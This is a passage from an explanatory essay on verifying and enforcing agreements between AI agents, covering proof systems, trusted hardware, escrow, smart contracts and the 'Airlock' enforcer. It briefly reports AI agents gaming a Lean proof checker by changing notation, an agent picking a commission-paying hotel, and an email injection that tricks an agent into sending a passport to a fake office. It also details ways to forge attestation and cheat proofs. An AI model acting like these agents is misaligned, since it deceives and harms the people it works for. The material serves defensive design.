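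*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, expresses doubt that this will lead to practical attacks, because the programs involved are still highly contrived. That is reassuring when an honest party writes the program, but Bob could contrive one deliberately, so Alice should insist on a standard network design and let him choose only the weights.

*Sable* uses both GKR and Fiat–Shamir. The published attack doesn't apply directly to an ordinary language model, because the model doesn't compute the hash that produces the challenges, though weights could conceivably compute a hash. The risk may grow when developers shrink proofs by recursion, which means proving that a verifier accepted a longer proof, because the proved program then has to compute the hash. *Sable*'s developers have built the first component for recursion. Alice would want the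 developers, not Bob, to fix the proved program in advance.

Designers can also choose a hash function too complex for the proved program to compute. If Alice and Bob are both online, a simpler remedy is for Alice to send random challenges herself, but the proof then convinces only her and takes many rounds of messages.

A more ordinary mistake is to leave something out of the hash. Take the earlier exchange in which Bob proved that he knew the weights behind his commitment C. Suppose the challenge is a hash of his first message, T, but not of C. He picks T = 9, gets the challenge 3, and makes up the replies 1, 1 and 1. He then solves Alice's equation for C:

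2 × 3 × 4 = 9 × C³ (mod 23)

The answer is C = 4, so he has a valid proof for a commitment he made without choosing any weights. Alice is safe from this version of the attack if she received C beforehand, but he might do the same with the observation or the move. The hash should cover C, the observation, the move and her nonce.

### Secrets left over from the setup

Some proof systems need public parameters that somebody computes from a secret number. *ZKTorch* (2025), which can prove 61 common types of neural-network layer, uses KZG, a commitment scheme that needs such parameters. Roughly, Bob treats his weights as a curve and commits to the curve's value at the secret number, which nobody is supposed to know.

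Suppose Bob does know the point, and it is 7. His weights give the line 2 − 5X, as in the sum-check example, and its value at 7 is −33. The weights −5 and −9 give the line −5 − 4X, which also has the value −33 at 7. Bob can therefore commit to a policy that sometimes cooperates and later open the commitment as one that never does.

Developers usually generate these parameters in a ceremony with many participants. The ceremony is safe if at least one participant destroys their share of the secret. Alice could join the ceremony herself or choose a system that has no secret to leak, such as FlashProve, *Sable* or the one in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*.

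The two families also depend on different mathematical problems. ZKTorch and zkLLM use elliptic curves, which allow very short proofs but would fail against a large quantum computer. FlashProve and *Sable* use hash functions, which should resist one, but their proofs are a hundred or more times longer. None of the four relies on lattice problems, so advances in solving those wouldn't weaken them. A faster general algorithm for logic problems would matter only if it could handle something as complex as a modern hash function in practice.

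Even the hash-based systems depend on some unproved mathematics if their designers want short proofs. Many use a test called FRI to check that committed data has the right form. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) cites work on the gap between FRI's proved and conjectured security. *Sable* uses only proved limits for its version of the test. Treating the hash as random, it puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 1 in 10^31 per attempt.

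### Studying the answers

Checks that take less computation provide less certainty than these proofs. For example, an auditor who can only send questions to Bob's agent can compare its answers with those of the model Bob claims to use.

Suppose the claimed model cooperates in 90 per cent of certain games and a cheaper substitute in 85 per cent. Telling them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction takes about 470 independent answers. If Bob uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the number rises to about 40,000. The method works only if Bob treats the auditor like anyone else, since he could otherwise use the claimed model for the audit and another for the game. Alice learns almost nothing about which model he used from a single move, because both models can produce it.

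### Running the model again

An auditor with the weights can rerun some of Bob's moves, chosen at random after he has sent them. If the auditor reruns 1 per cent of moves, one false move has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected. Defecting gains Bob 1, so a fine would have to exceed 100 to deter him. When one move decides everything, the auditor should rerun that move, which takes about as much compute as running the model once, while a proof takes 40 to 90 times as much. But Bob has to show his weights to an auditor, or to an attested enclave, that both players trust.

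Because of floating-point noise, an honest rerun on another type of GPU gives slightly different numbers. *TOPLOC* stores a compact fingerprint of the network's internal values that still matches despite these differences. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and checking it is much faster than producing the reply. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, but those tests can't rule out an attack designed to fool it. The auditor must also check that Bob's move follows from the internal values, because he could run the right model and then report the wrong word.

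Any tolerance for noise lets Bob choose between moves with nearly equal scores. If the model scores "cooperate" at 5.02 and "defect" at 5.00, and the auditor accepts any choice within 0.05 of the best, Bob can report either move. Repeated cheating of this sort may show up as a pattern over a long reply, but not in a single move. Alice and Bob could agree in advance how to settle near-ties, for example by counting them as defection.

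### Checking parts of the calculation

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to all the intermediate values, then opens only a few randomly chosen paths through the calculation. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on Llama-2-7B and a small image classifier. The chance of catching a false step depends on the share of paths that would reveal it. If one path in a hundred would, a check of 300 random paths misses it about 5 per cent of the time. Alice can ask for more paths in an important game, but each one shows her more of the calculation.

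In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) build their checks on methods that hide a customer's prompt from the company running the model. They consider zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models because of the extra computation, and offer their checks as an alternative that needs less computation.

*Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model, has the customer check the server's matrix multiplications, so the server does no extra work. A classic method by Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how such a check can be cheap. Suppose a layer has the rows (2, −3) and (1, 1), and its input is (4, 2). The correct output is (2, 6). Beforehand, Alice picks two secret numbers, 5 and 7, multiplies the rows by them and adds the results, which gives (17, −8). When Bob reports (2, 6), she checks that

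5 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 17 × 4 − 8 × 2

Both sides are 52. If he reports (0, 6), the left side is 42 and she rejects it. For a large layer, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. With *Maverick*, a customer of Llama 4 stores 3.3 GB instead of the model's 400 GB.

If Alice's secret numbers come from a large enough range, this kind of check catches nearly every false multiplication, so it works even when one move decides the game. But someone who has the weights must prepare her stored values without telling Bob the secret numbers. In Freivalds' method, Alice also sees each layer's input and output, and with enough of them she could solve for the weights. The method therefore suits a public model better than a hidden policy.

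## Can an agreement be enforced without knowing the agent's program?

Alice could insist that both players hand whatever is at stake to a neutral enforcer, instead of trying to find out what Bob's agent runs or how it will behave. Wei Dai's jointly built machine, described earlier, is one example of such an enforcer. Both players can read the enforcer's program in advance, so they need evidence only about that program, not about each other's agents.

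### Depositing the stakes

Suppose each player in the running example owns a ticket worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other player. Cooperating means giving the ticket away, and defecting means keeping it. If the enforcer receives both tickets by Friday, it swaps them. Otherwise, it returns any ticket it has received.

| | Bob deposits | Bob does not deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Alice deposits | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
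| Alice does not deposit | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Alice never loses by depositing, whatever she believes about Bob. Bob can no longer earn 4, because the enforcer never gives him Alice's ticket while he still has his own.

Bob's code doesn't matter, because his ticket leaves his control before Alice's reaches him. He can rewrite his agent's prompt, restore an old copy or start ten agents that defect, but he can't take the ticket back. Unplugging his server after Alice has paid doesn't help him either.

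This works only for things the enforcer can hold, so it can't secure conduct such as Bob's earlier promise not to undercut Alice's prices. It also works poorly for information, since Alice could deposit a customer list and keep a copy. If Bob has promised to do some work, the enforcer can withhold his pay but can't make him do it.

### Smart contracts as escrow

A smart contract can enforce the agreement. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025), each player deposits a stake and submits a rule for reacting to the other's move. With two possible moves, there are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other's move, or do the opposite. A coordinating contract looks for a pair of moves that fits both rules, carries it out and returns any unused deposits.

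If Alice chooses to match, Bob's options are:

| Bob's rule | Pairs of moves that fit both rules | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Both cooperate, or both defect | 3, if the contract picks the better pair |
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate | 3 |
| Always defect | Both defect | 1 |
| Do the opposite | None | 1, if the contract refunds both players |

Neither Bob nor Alice can do better than matching, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Matching also guarantees Alice a payoff of at least 1. The rule resembles the matching program, but it responds to Bob's move instead of his source code, so an extra space in his code makes no difference, and neither rule has to contain the other's hash.

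The method extends to groups. Suppose three players fund a shared project, and each agrees to match the average of the other two payments, rounded down. If one never pays and the others each pay x, then x must equal x/2 rounded down, so x must be 0. The player who never pays gets nothing from the project because nobody funds it.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a smart contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one, which is useful because nobody can sue an AI agent. The players have to trust the contract's code and the blockchain that runs it. If the agreement concerns anything outside the blockchain, such as the condition of a building, they also have to trust whoever reports it.

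Some terms of an agreement are hard to write as code. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate contracts before playing a game together. Two versions of the experiment turn the agreed terms into a format that the game enforces automatically. A third keeps them in ordinary language, so the players depend on a judge's interpretation.

### A proof before every action

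Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose an enforcer for agents that book hotels, send documents or spend money. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, but both sides sign a formal contract with three constraints:

- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros.
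- The family's passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a language model and prompt that both sides fixed at signing.

The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which both sides check by remote attestation before they sign the contract. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agent can affect the outside world only through requests to the Airlock to run one of the contract's tools, such as "book" or "send passport". With each request, the agent must supply a proof that the constraints will hold throughout the operation, whatever the hotel or bank replies. The Airlock runs the tool only after checking that the proof is valid.

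Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the constraints, and D(s, s′) that the requested operation could lead from s to s′. Slightly simplified, the agent has to prove that

if C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′)

for every s that fits what the agent can see, and every s′. It must also prove that at least one outcome is possible. Otherwise, it could request an operation that the tool's description doesn't cover, and the statement would be true only because there were no outcomes to check.

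Early in the example, the agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is within the budget, but the hotel has no recorded rating. The booking would break the third constraint, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the request. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock reuses the recorded answer.

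Next it tries Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and asks to book one night for 900 euros. If the booking fails, nothing changes. If it succeeds, the family has committed 900 of its 2,000 euros, the hotel's rating is above 7 and the passport hasn't moved. The constraints hold in both cases, so the agent can prove the statement, and the Airlock makes the booking.

The Airlock doesn't need to detect bad intentions. When an email tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to a fake visa office, the request fails because the recipient isn't the consulate.

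A fixed spending rule would be simpler but more restrictive. A limit of 600 euros a night would protect the budget, but it would forbid one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though they cost only 1,900 in total. With proofs, the agent can choose any plan that complies with the contract.

Once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

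Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees for every possible agent, including a malicious one, and provide computer-checked proofs in Lean:

- **Commitment:** The constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes.
- **Completion:** The contract ends in at most one of three ways. It never starts, it pays out after the agent has proved the goal, or it terminates under the agreed conditions. If there is a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

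Neither guarantee means that the agent will manage to arrange the trip, or that the bank will complete the payment.

### What the Airlock leaves to trust

The guarantees hold regardless of the agent's code or motives, provided that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as written, and the agent can reach the protected accounts or documents only through the Airlock. If the Airlock runs in a TEE on Bob's own server, the hardware attacks described earlier apply to it too.

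The Airlock itself has to write the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited a system for submitting Lean proofs by changing the notation. An agent could use this trick to replace a hard statement with "true" and then prove that.

The Airlock's records must also match what actually happens. It records the maximum charge for each payment before sending it. If it waited for the receipt, an agent with a budget of 2,000 euros could send two payments of 1,500 euros before either receipt arrived, and each would appear to be within budget. Recording the maximum first keeps the agent within budget only if the payment company never charges more than that maximum.

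Some assumptions are about people outside the system. A booking confirmation can be authentic, but the hotel may still cancel the room. A hotel could also write its description to raise the rating a language model gives it.

The contract itself may be wrong. If it requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, the agent can satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI agents could draft contracts and look for such cases before anyone signs. The researchers have not yet measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time, or what resources this takes.

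The paper covers one agent under one contract. Alice and Bob's swap involves two agents but is much simpler, because the enforcer can check directly whether both tickets have arrived.

### Replacing the mediator with a computation

A human or corporate mediator may exploit what it learns. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* gives examples from blockchains, where whoever orders the transactions can see a large pending purchase and buy first. An auctioneer can insert a false bid after seeing the real ones. A mediator who certifies which programs agents run could take bribes to lie, since no single agent could prove it.

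Secure multi-party computation lets the players calculate what a mediator would have told them, without revealing their private data to anyone. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are willing to pay 12, 30 and 25 for a shared service and want to know only the total. Each splits their number into three random parts that add up to it modulo 100, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part for Alice | Part for Bob | Part for Carol |
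|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's 12 | 40 | 55 | 17 |
| Bob's 30 | 81 | 9 | 40 |
| Carol's 25 | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 81 | 84 | 2 |

The players announce the three sums, which add up to 167, or 67 modulo 100. That is the correct total, and the parts Alice received look random to her. Multiplication takes more messages, but with addition and multiplication the players can compute any rule that a mediator could follow.

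The players have to trust that not too many of them will collude. They also can't tell whether everyone enters their true value, so Bob can enter 3 when he would pay 30. He can also wait for the other two sums, work out the total and refuse to announce his own. The computation only produces an answer, so to make it binding, the players need something like a smart contract that holds their deposits and fines anyone who quits.

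### Agents that can forget

A buyer usually wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it he no longer needs to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes using AI agents that can prove they will forget. If Alice is selling a customer list, Bob's agent can read it inside a TEE. The attested program releases the list to Bob if he pays and deletes it if he doesn't.

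Alice's agent could inspect Bob's private policy in the same way and output only one word, "cooperate" or "defect". The output has to be short because an agent that could, for instance, name a price to ten decimal places could hide part of the policy in the digits.

Forgetting can also help the one who forgets. In an example from Schlegel and Sun, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The most he will pay each day is a fixed amount, which the shop knows only to be somewhere between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers him, it charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. He expects this, so he buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him. The shop earns

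0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

on average. If the shop can prove that it will forget him, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5.

The players must trust the TEE to delete the data and leak nothing, and they must be sure that nobody has another copy. An agent that saw the list only inside the TEE can meet the second condition. Alice's firm had the list all along and probably has backups, so Bob can't be sure that she won't sell it again.

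| Method | What it controls | What the players must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Deposits on its blockchain | The code, the blockchain and anyone who reports outside events |
| Airlock | Deposits, documents and the agent's tools | The host's hardware, the proof checker, the tool descriptions, the outside services and the contract's wording |
| Multi-party computation | Who learns what | That not too many participants collude, and that the inputs are honest |
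| Forgetting in a TEE | What leaves the TEE | The hardware, and that no other copy exists |

### Threats, cartels and commitments nobody can stop

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Ransomware victims may refuse to pay because they doubt that the attacker will restore their data. If an Airlock held the decryption key and released it on payment, more victims would pay, and attacks would become more profitable.

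Stronger enforcement can also harm people outside the agreement. For example, two competing firms could each deposit money that they would lose if they lowered their prices. The contract might work as the firms intended while their customers paid more.

These devices also allow unfair first demands like the one Wei Dai described. Gudmundsson and Hougaard cite work showing that a player who moves second can change what the first player does by committing to an irrational response. Forgetting can have a similar effect. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet seller asks for $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. If the seller sees that the buyer will keep forgetting how long they have bargained, he can't wear her down, so he accepts her offer.

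Commitments can be dangerous when circumstances change or somebody has made a mistake. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. Such a threat deters an enemy only if people can't easily cancel it, but that also makes it harder to stop a launch after a false alarm. In 2003 an automated US missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

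Some commitment devices have the opposite weakness. If Bob trains his agent to keep a promise, he can escape it by shutting the agent down. A deposit prevents this for the ticket swap, because the enforcer already has what it needs. The Airlock can likewise refund the family if the travel agent stops working. But whoever hosts the Airlock can shut it down too, and a promise that only the agent can carry out still fails if the agent is shut down.

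Restricting what contracts can say would prevent some of the harm. In Gudmundsson and Hougaard's version of the running game, Bob can't demand that Alice always cooperate while he cooperates 40 per cent of the time, because none of the four rules expresses that demand. If both players submit their rules without seeing each other's, neither can commit first. Restricting contracts this way would not prevent two firms from fixing prices, since both want the agreement.

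Forgetting can also weaken threats. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that kills business owners who offer too little, to frighten the next ones. If all the owners visibly forget the past, the gang can't build a reputation, so it accepts low offers. It would not help if only one owner forgot, because the gang would still want to frighten the others.

A contract can reduce the danger from mistakes by letting the parties cancel it if both agree. This option doesn't weaken Alice's protection against Bob, because he can't cancel without her. It doesn't help if the mistake benefits one of them, or against a threat that its maker wants to be irreversible. For nuclear weapons and similar cases, the alternative is to forbid automatic commitments and keep a person in control.

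Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that Airlock hosts could require approval or disclosure for certain contracts. They acknowledge that somebody would still have to decide which agreements to allow. Hosts could enforce that decision by refusing to run a contract, but on a public blockchain there may be nobody who can refuse.

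## How much can be staked on this evidence?

All the evidence described so far can fail, so Alice has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular game. Let q be the chance that a partner with a valid attestation report is a forger who defects. If Alice cooperates, she earns 3 from an honest partner and nothing from a forger. If she refuses, both players defect and she earns 1. Cooperating therefore pays if

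3(1 − q) > 1

which means that q must be below 2/3. She can tolerate this many forgers because an honest partner gains her 2, while a forger costs her only 1.

For other games, let R be her payoff from mutual cooperation, P her payoff from refusing and S her payoff when cheated. Cooperating pays if (1 − q)R + qS is greater than P, or

q < (R − P)/(R − S)

Suppose cooperating also means showing the partner a customer list, which a forger would misuse. R and P are still 3 and 1, but S falls.

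| Alice's payoff when cheated | Highest q at which she should cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| −7 | 20% |
| −97 | 2% |
| −1,997 | 0.1% |

Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves the threshold where it was. It may well raise q, though, because larger stakes attract more forgers.

### When forgery pays

Defecting earns Bob 1 more than cooperating, whether his partner is honest or another forger. Forgery therefore doesn't become less profitable as it spreads. If a unit of payoff is worth v dollars, and a forgery costs c dollars and serves N games, it pays when

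Nv > c

A player without a TEE gains even more. Alice would otherwise refuse him, so forgery raises his payoff from 1 to 4.

Chuang and colleagues built a memory interposer for less than $1,000. At that price, forgery pays in a single game if a unit is worth more than $1,000, or over 1,000 games if a unit is worth more than $1. But the price covers only parts. It excludes the server, which needs at least eight memory modules before Intel's TEEs will switch on, and the research, such as working out which addresses each module holds and changing the operating system so that the useful data passed through the one channel they could watch. Someone attacking a rented server would also have to get into the building.

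Later forgers can read the paper instead of repeating the research. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, extracting a key takes about 15 minutes. The forger can then use the key to sign reports for any number of games until the vendor revokes it and Alice's verifier receives the revocation.

To see how q depends on the stakes, suppose that of every 100 potential partners, 1 could forge reports for $1,000, 20 could do so for $20,000, and the other 79 would need $1 million. Each forgery lasts for 100 games, and everyone who can profit from forgery does so. These numbers are invented, but any spread of costs gives a similar pattern.

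| Value of one unit | Gain from 100 games | q |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 0% |
| $100 | $10,000 | 1% |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 21% |
| $20,000 | $2 million | 100% |

In the running game, Alice should cooperate in the first three cases. If being cheated would leave her with −7, she should already refuse at $1,000 a unit.

The table assumes that forgers and honest players play equally often, but a forger has reason to play more. If 1 player in 100 is a forger who plays 50 times as often as an honest player, forgers account for 50 of every 149 appearances, and q is 34 per cent.

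### Revoking stolen keys

Revocation lowers N. Chuang and colleagues published their attack on 28 October 2025, and Intel told verifiers to download a revocation list updated on 9 November, 12 days later. At 100 games a day, a forger could have played 1,200 games in that time. A forger who paid $1,000 for a key would have profited if a unit was worth more than 83 cents. Chuang and colleagues also set up a bot that produced forged reports with a genuine Intel key, so its users could forge a report for almost nothing.

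Even then, a verifier with an older copy of the list would have accepted the forgeries. Intel's lists expire 30 days after download, so a copy downloaded on 8 November could have stayed in use for almost another month.

In that case the people who took the key announced it. A real forger would keep quiet, and he would not need to sign anything as incriminating as "defect". He could fail to pay, which would look to Alice like a broken network connection. Victims would have to pool their complaints to notice that the failures all involved the same chip. Elod's *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's user forum, raises the possibility that somebody could extract a key months or years before selling the processor second-hand, and use it only later.

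Firmware flaws take longer to deal with than single stolen keys. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that new data for recognising outdated machines becomes the default only 12 months after Intel discloses the flaws. For the TDX flaws disclosed on 10 February 2026, this happens on 10 February 2027, and until then Alice has to request the early version of the data.

A strict policy also excludes honest users. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes this problem at CyberLink, whose PowerDVD software relied on SGX to stop people copying Blu-ray discs. Rejecting unpatched computers would have shut out many customers, so CyberLink accepted them, and researchers used one to break the copy protection. Alice loses 2 whenever she turns away an honest partner with an unpatched computer. She can apply the threshold to unpatched computers as a separate group, accepting them for small stakes and refusing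 them for large ones.

### Limiting what one chip can win

Alice and other players could cap the number of games per chip. If a forgery costs $1,000 and a unit is worth $10, a limit of 99 games makes forgery unprofitable. The players need a shared record of games to enforce the cap, or Bob could play 99 games with each of ten groups that don't share their records.

The limit also has to count something that is hard to replace. Secret Network, a blockchain for private smart contracts, identifies each machine by a number derived from its processor. The network's *Semi-Permissioned Model* warns that this number changes when the owner resets SGX in the machine's settings. If the limit counted these numbers, Bob could reset his chip, spend another 15 minutes extracting the new key and start again. Under Intel's scheme for provider certificates, mentioned earlier, a reset also cancels the provider's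 signature, so Bob would have to go back to the provider each time.

Alice can also reduce what Bob can gain by cheating in each game. If the players exchange their payments in 30 instalments and stop at the first missing one, Bob can cheat on only one instalment. His gain falls to a thirtieth of a unit, so he needs 30 times as many games to recover the cost of a forgery. This doesn't work for something indivisible, such as a secret.

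### Reports from several vendors

Suppose Alice accepts Bob's move only if attested programs on an Intel machine and an AMD machine both sign it. If Bob has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each machine, and the two breaks are independent, he has a 0.25 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.05) of breaking both.

The two machines do not fail independently if one method breaks both. Suppose 4 percentage points of Bob's 5 per cent chance of breaking each machine come from a shared weakness. He then has about a 4.01 per cent chance of breaking both, so the second report hardly helps.

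Requiring a report from a second vendor's chip seems to add little protection against the known attacks on memory encryption. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption has the same weaknesses, so the interposer that Chuang and colleagues built works on both companies' chips, as does Battering RAM. A report from an NVIDIA GPU also adds little, because once the researchers had forged the CPU's report, they could borrow a GPU report from another computer. A second vendor would help more against a flaw in one company's firmware, such as those in AMD's internal network.

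For the same effort, Alice gets more independence by using a different kind of evidence, such as a provider's certificate that the chip is in its data centre. Bob's interposer doesn't help him forge that certificate.

Extra machines also make secrets less safe. If Bob's private policy runs on two machines, an attacker needs to break only one to read it. If each machine has an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken, the chance of a leak rises from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent.

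### Who should be allowed to take part?

WireTap includes four blockchain networks' systems among its targets. On Secret Network's test network, a forged report was enough to obtain the secret seed that the nodes share. The paper recommends "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes" and requiring further permission. Many blockchain developers dislike this advice because they want networks that anyone can join without permission.

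Known operators have more to lose. If Bob's hosting business is worth $1 million and he has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and ruined, forgery has to gain him $100,000 more to be worth the risk. For a large cloud company, the loss could run to billions. The deterrent is weaker when a government is behind the attack. According to the forum post, a US national security letter can compel a company to hand over records and forbid it from telling the customer, and the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

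The post argues that whoever controls an invitation list controls the network, so a network that has one isn't really decentralised. It proposes letting anyone join whose hosting provider signs for their machine. One reader replied that this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author answered that secure buildings are the best available protection against interposers, and that Intel's scheme would let smaller hosts sign too. He or she conceded, though, that governments could still pressure providers. Another reader thought that vetting by existing members might make a network less concentrated, because it stops one person from joining under many names.

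In practice the networks have mostly followed the researchers' advice:

- Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes, drew up a list of trusted ones and changed its seed. It later let machines on Microsoft's cloud join freely, while others need a place on the list, usually through a vote. It still says that it values open entry.
- Phala replied that arbitrary SGX machines could not join its network anyway.
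- Flashbots allows operators of BuilderNet, its system for assembling Ethereum blocks, to use only approved clouds, and also checks their internet addresses. Its long-term aim is open entry.

The advice is strongest for networks like Secret Network, where one forger can take a secret that all members share. If each of 200 members has a 1 per cent chance of being a forger, the chance of at least one forger is 87 per cent. In the running game, a forger can take only what his own partners stake. Open entry is therefore defensible for small games between pairs of strangers, if they keep the stakes below the cost of a forgery.

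### Seals and sensors

A sealed enclosure could let Bob keep his own server. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes tamper-resistant hardware, which is slow and expensive to alter, from tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has altered it. Tamper resistance raises c, while tamper evidence lowers N by exposing the forger sooner. Inspectors can add cameras and acoustic or electromagnetic sensors, although the sensors may have weaknesses of their own.

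The hardware can also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that Bob can't take it away for 15 minutes unnoticed. This fails if he has already copied the key, because he can then use the copy to answer the challenges. Harack and colleagues consider both kinds of protection very difficult to achieve against a state with plenty of time and money.

Some researchers hope to make interposers and probes useless. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that regenerate their key from tiny irregularities in the silicon instead of storing the key. Probing tends to destroy these irregularities. The signing chip alone is scheduled to take four years.

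### Inspection by rivals

When the players are states, neither may trust any cloud company or chip vendor. Harack and colleagues propose that rivals inspect each other's hardware and then monitor it continuously. Suppose Alice and Bob are governments that have agreed to limit how they train AI systems. Bob could show that he complies as follows:

1. His data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code and data that it uses.
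2. He sends the code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together.
3. Programs there check that the material matches the commitments and obeys the agreed rules. Alice can add secret tests.
4. Alice learns the verdict but not the code or data.

The commitments can come from the TEEs in Bob's AI chips or from inspected network equipment that records commitments to all traffic. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, because they rely on different roots of trust. Someone who steals a chip's attestation key still has to explain the network record. These two sources are closer to being independent than a pair of reports from Intel and AMD.

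Inspection works less well for the chips themselves. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to check them all without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either, so taking one apart doesn't show that the others are unaltered. Suppose inspectors destroy 100 chips chosen at random from 10,000. If Bob has altered 100 of them, the inspectors have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If he has altered only one, the chance is 1 per cent, and that one chip may be enough to let him read secrets from the rest.

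The governments could instead do the checking with separate devices that use older, simpler chips, which inspectors can examine or the two sides can make together. Harack and colleagues estimate that developing such devices might take only several months of focused work, whereas building new mechanisms into AI chips would take years. They think states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Inspecting declared sites would not reveal a secret one, so states would still need satellite images and intelligence.

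The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Engineers developed equipment for it that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet factory. But for two strangers with a few dollars at stake, joint inspection would cost far more than the 2 units each gains from cooperation.

### Testing agents against attackers

Alice has little data for estimating q or c. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work that could supply some through *Scaling Trust*, a programme with nearly £50 million. The programme supports open-source tools, basic research and the Arena, a series of public competitions in which AI agents have to deal with one another securely. Its thesis, also called *Scaling Trust* (2026), recommends secure hardware for low stakes. For higher stakes, it recommends cryptography if the task is small enough or the users can accept the extra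 computation.

In an Arena challenge, each agent receives a task and a set of security rules, such as not leaking certain data, and judges score it on both. Some teams enter agents whose only aim is to make the others break their rules. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026. ARIA's programme page describes the funded projects and invites further proposals but reports no results.

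The competitions would measure how often agents fail under attack, which includes failures other than forged reports. Prizes could also give Alice a rough idea of c. If ARIA offered £50,000 for a forged report and nobody claimed it, she would have some reason to think forgery costs more than that, at least for the people who tried. But a forger who expected to earn more from using the key would have no reason to enter.
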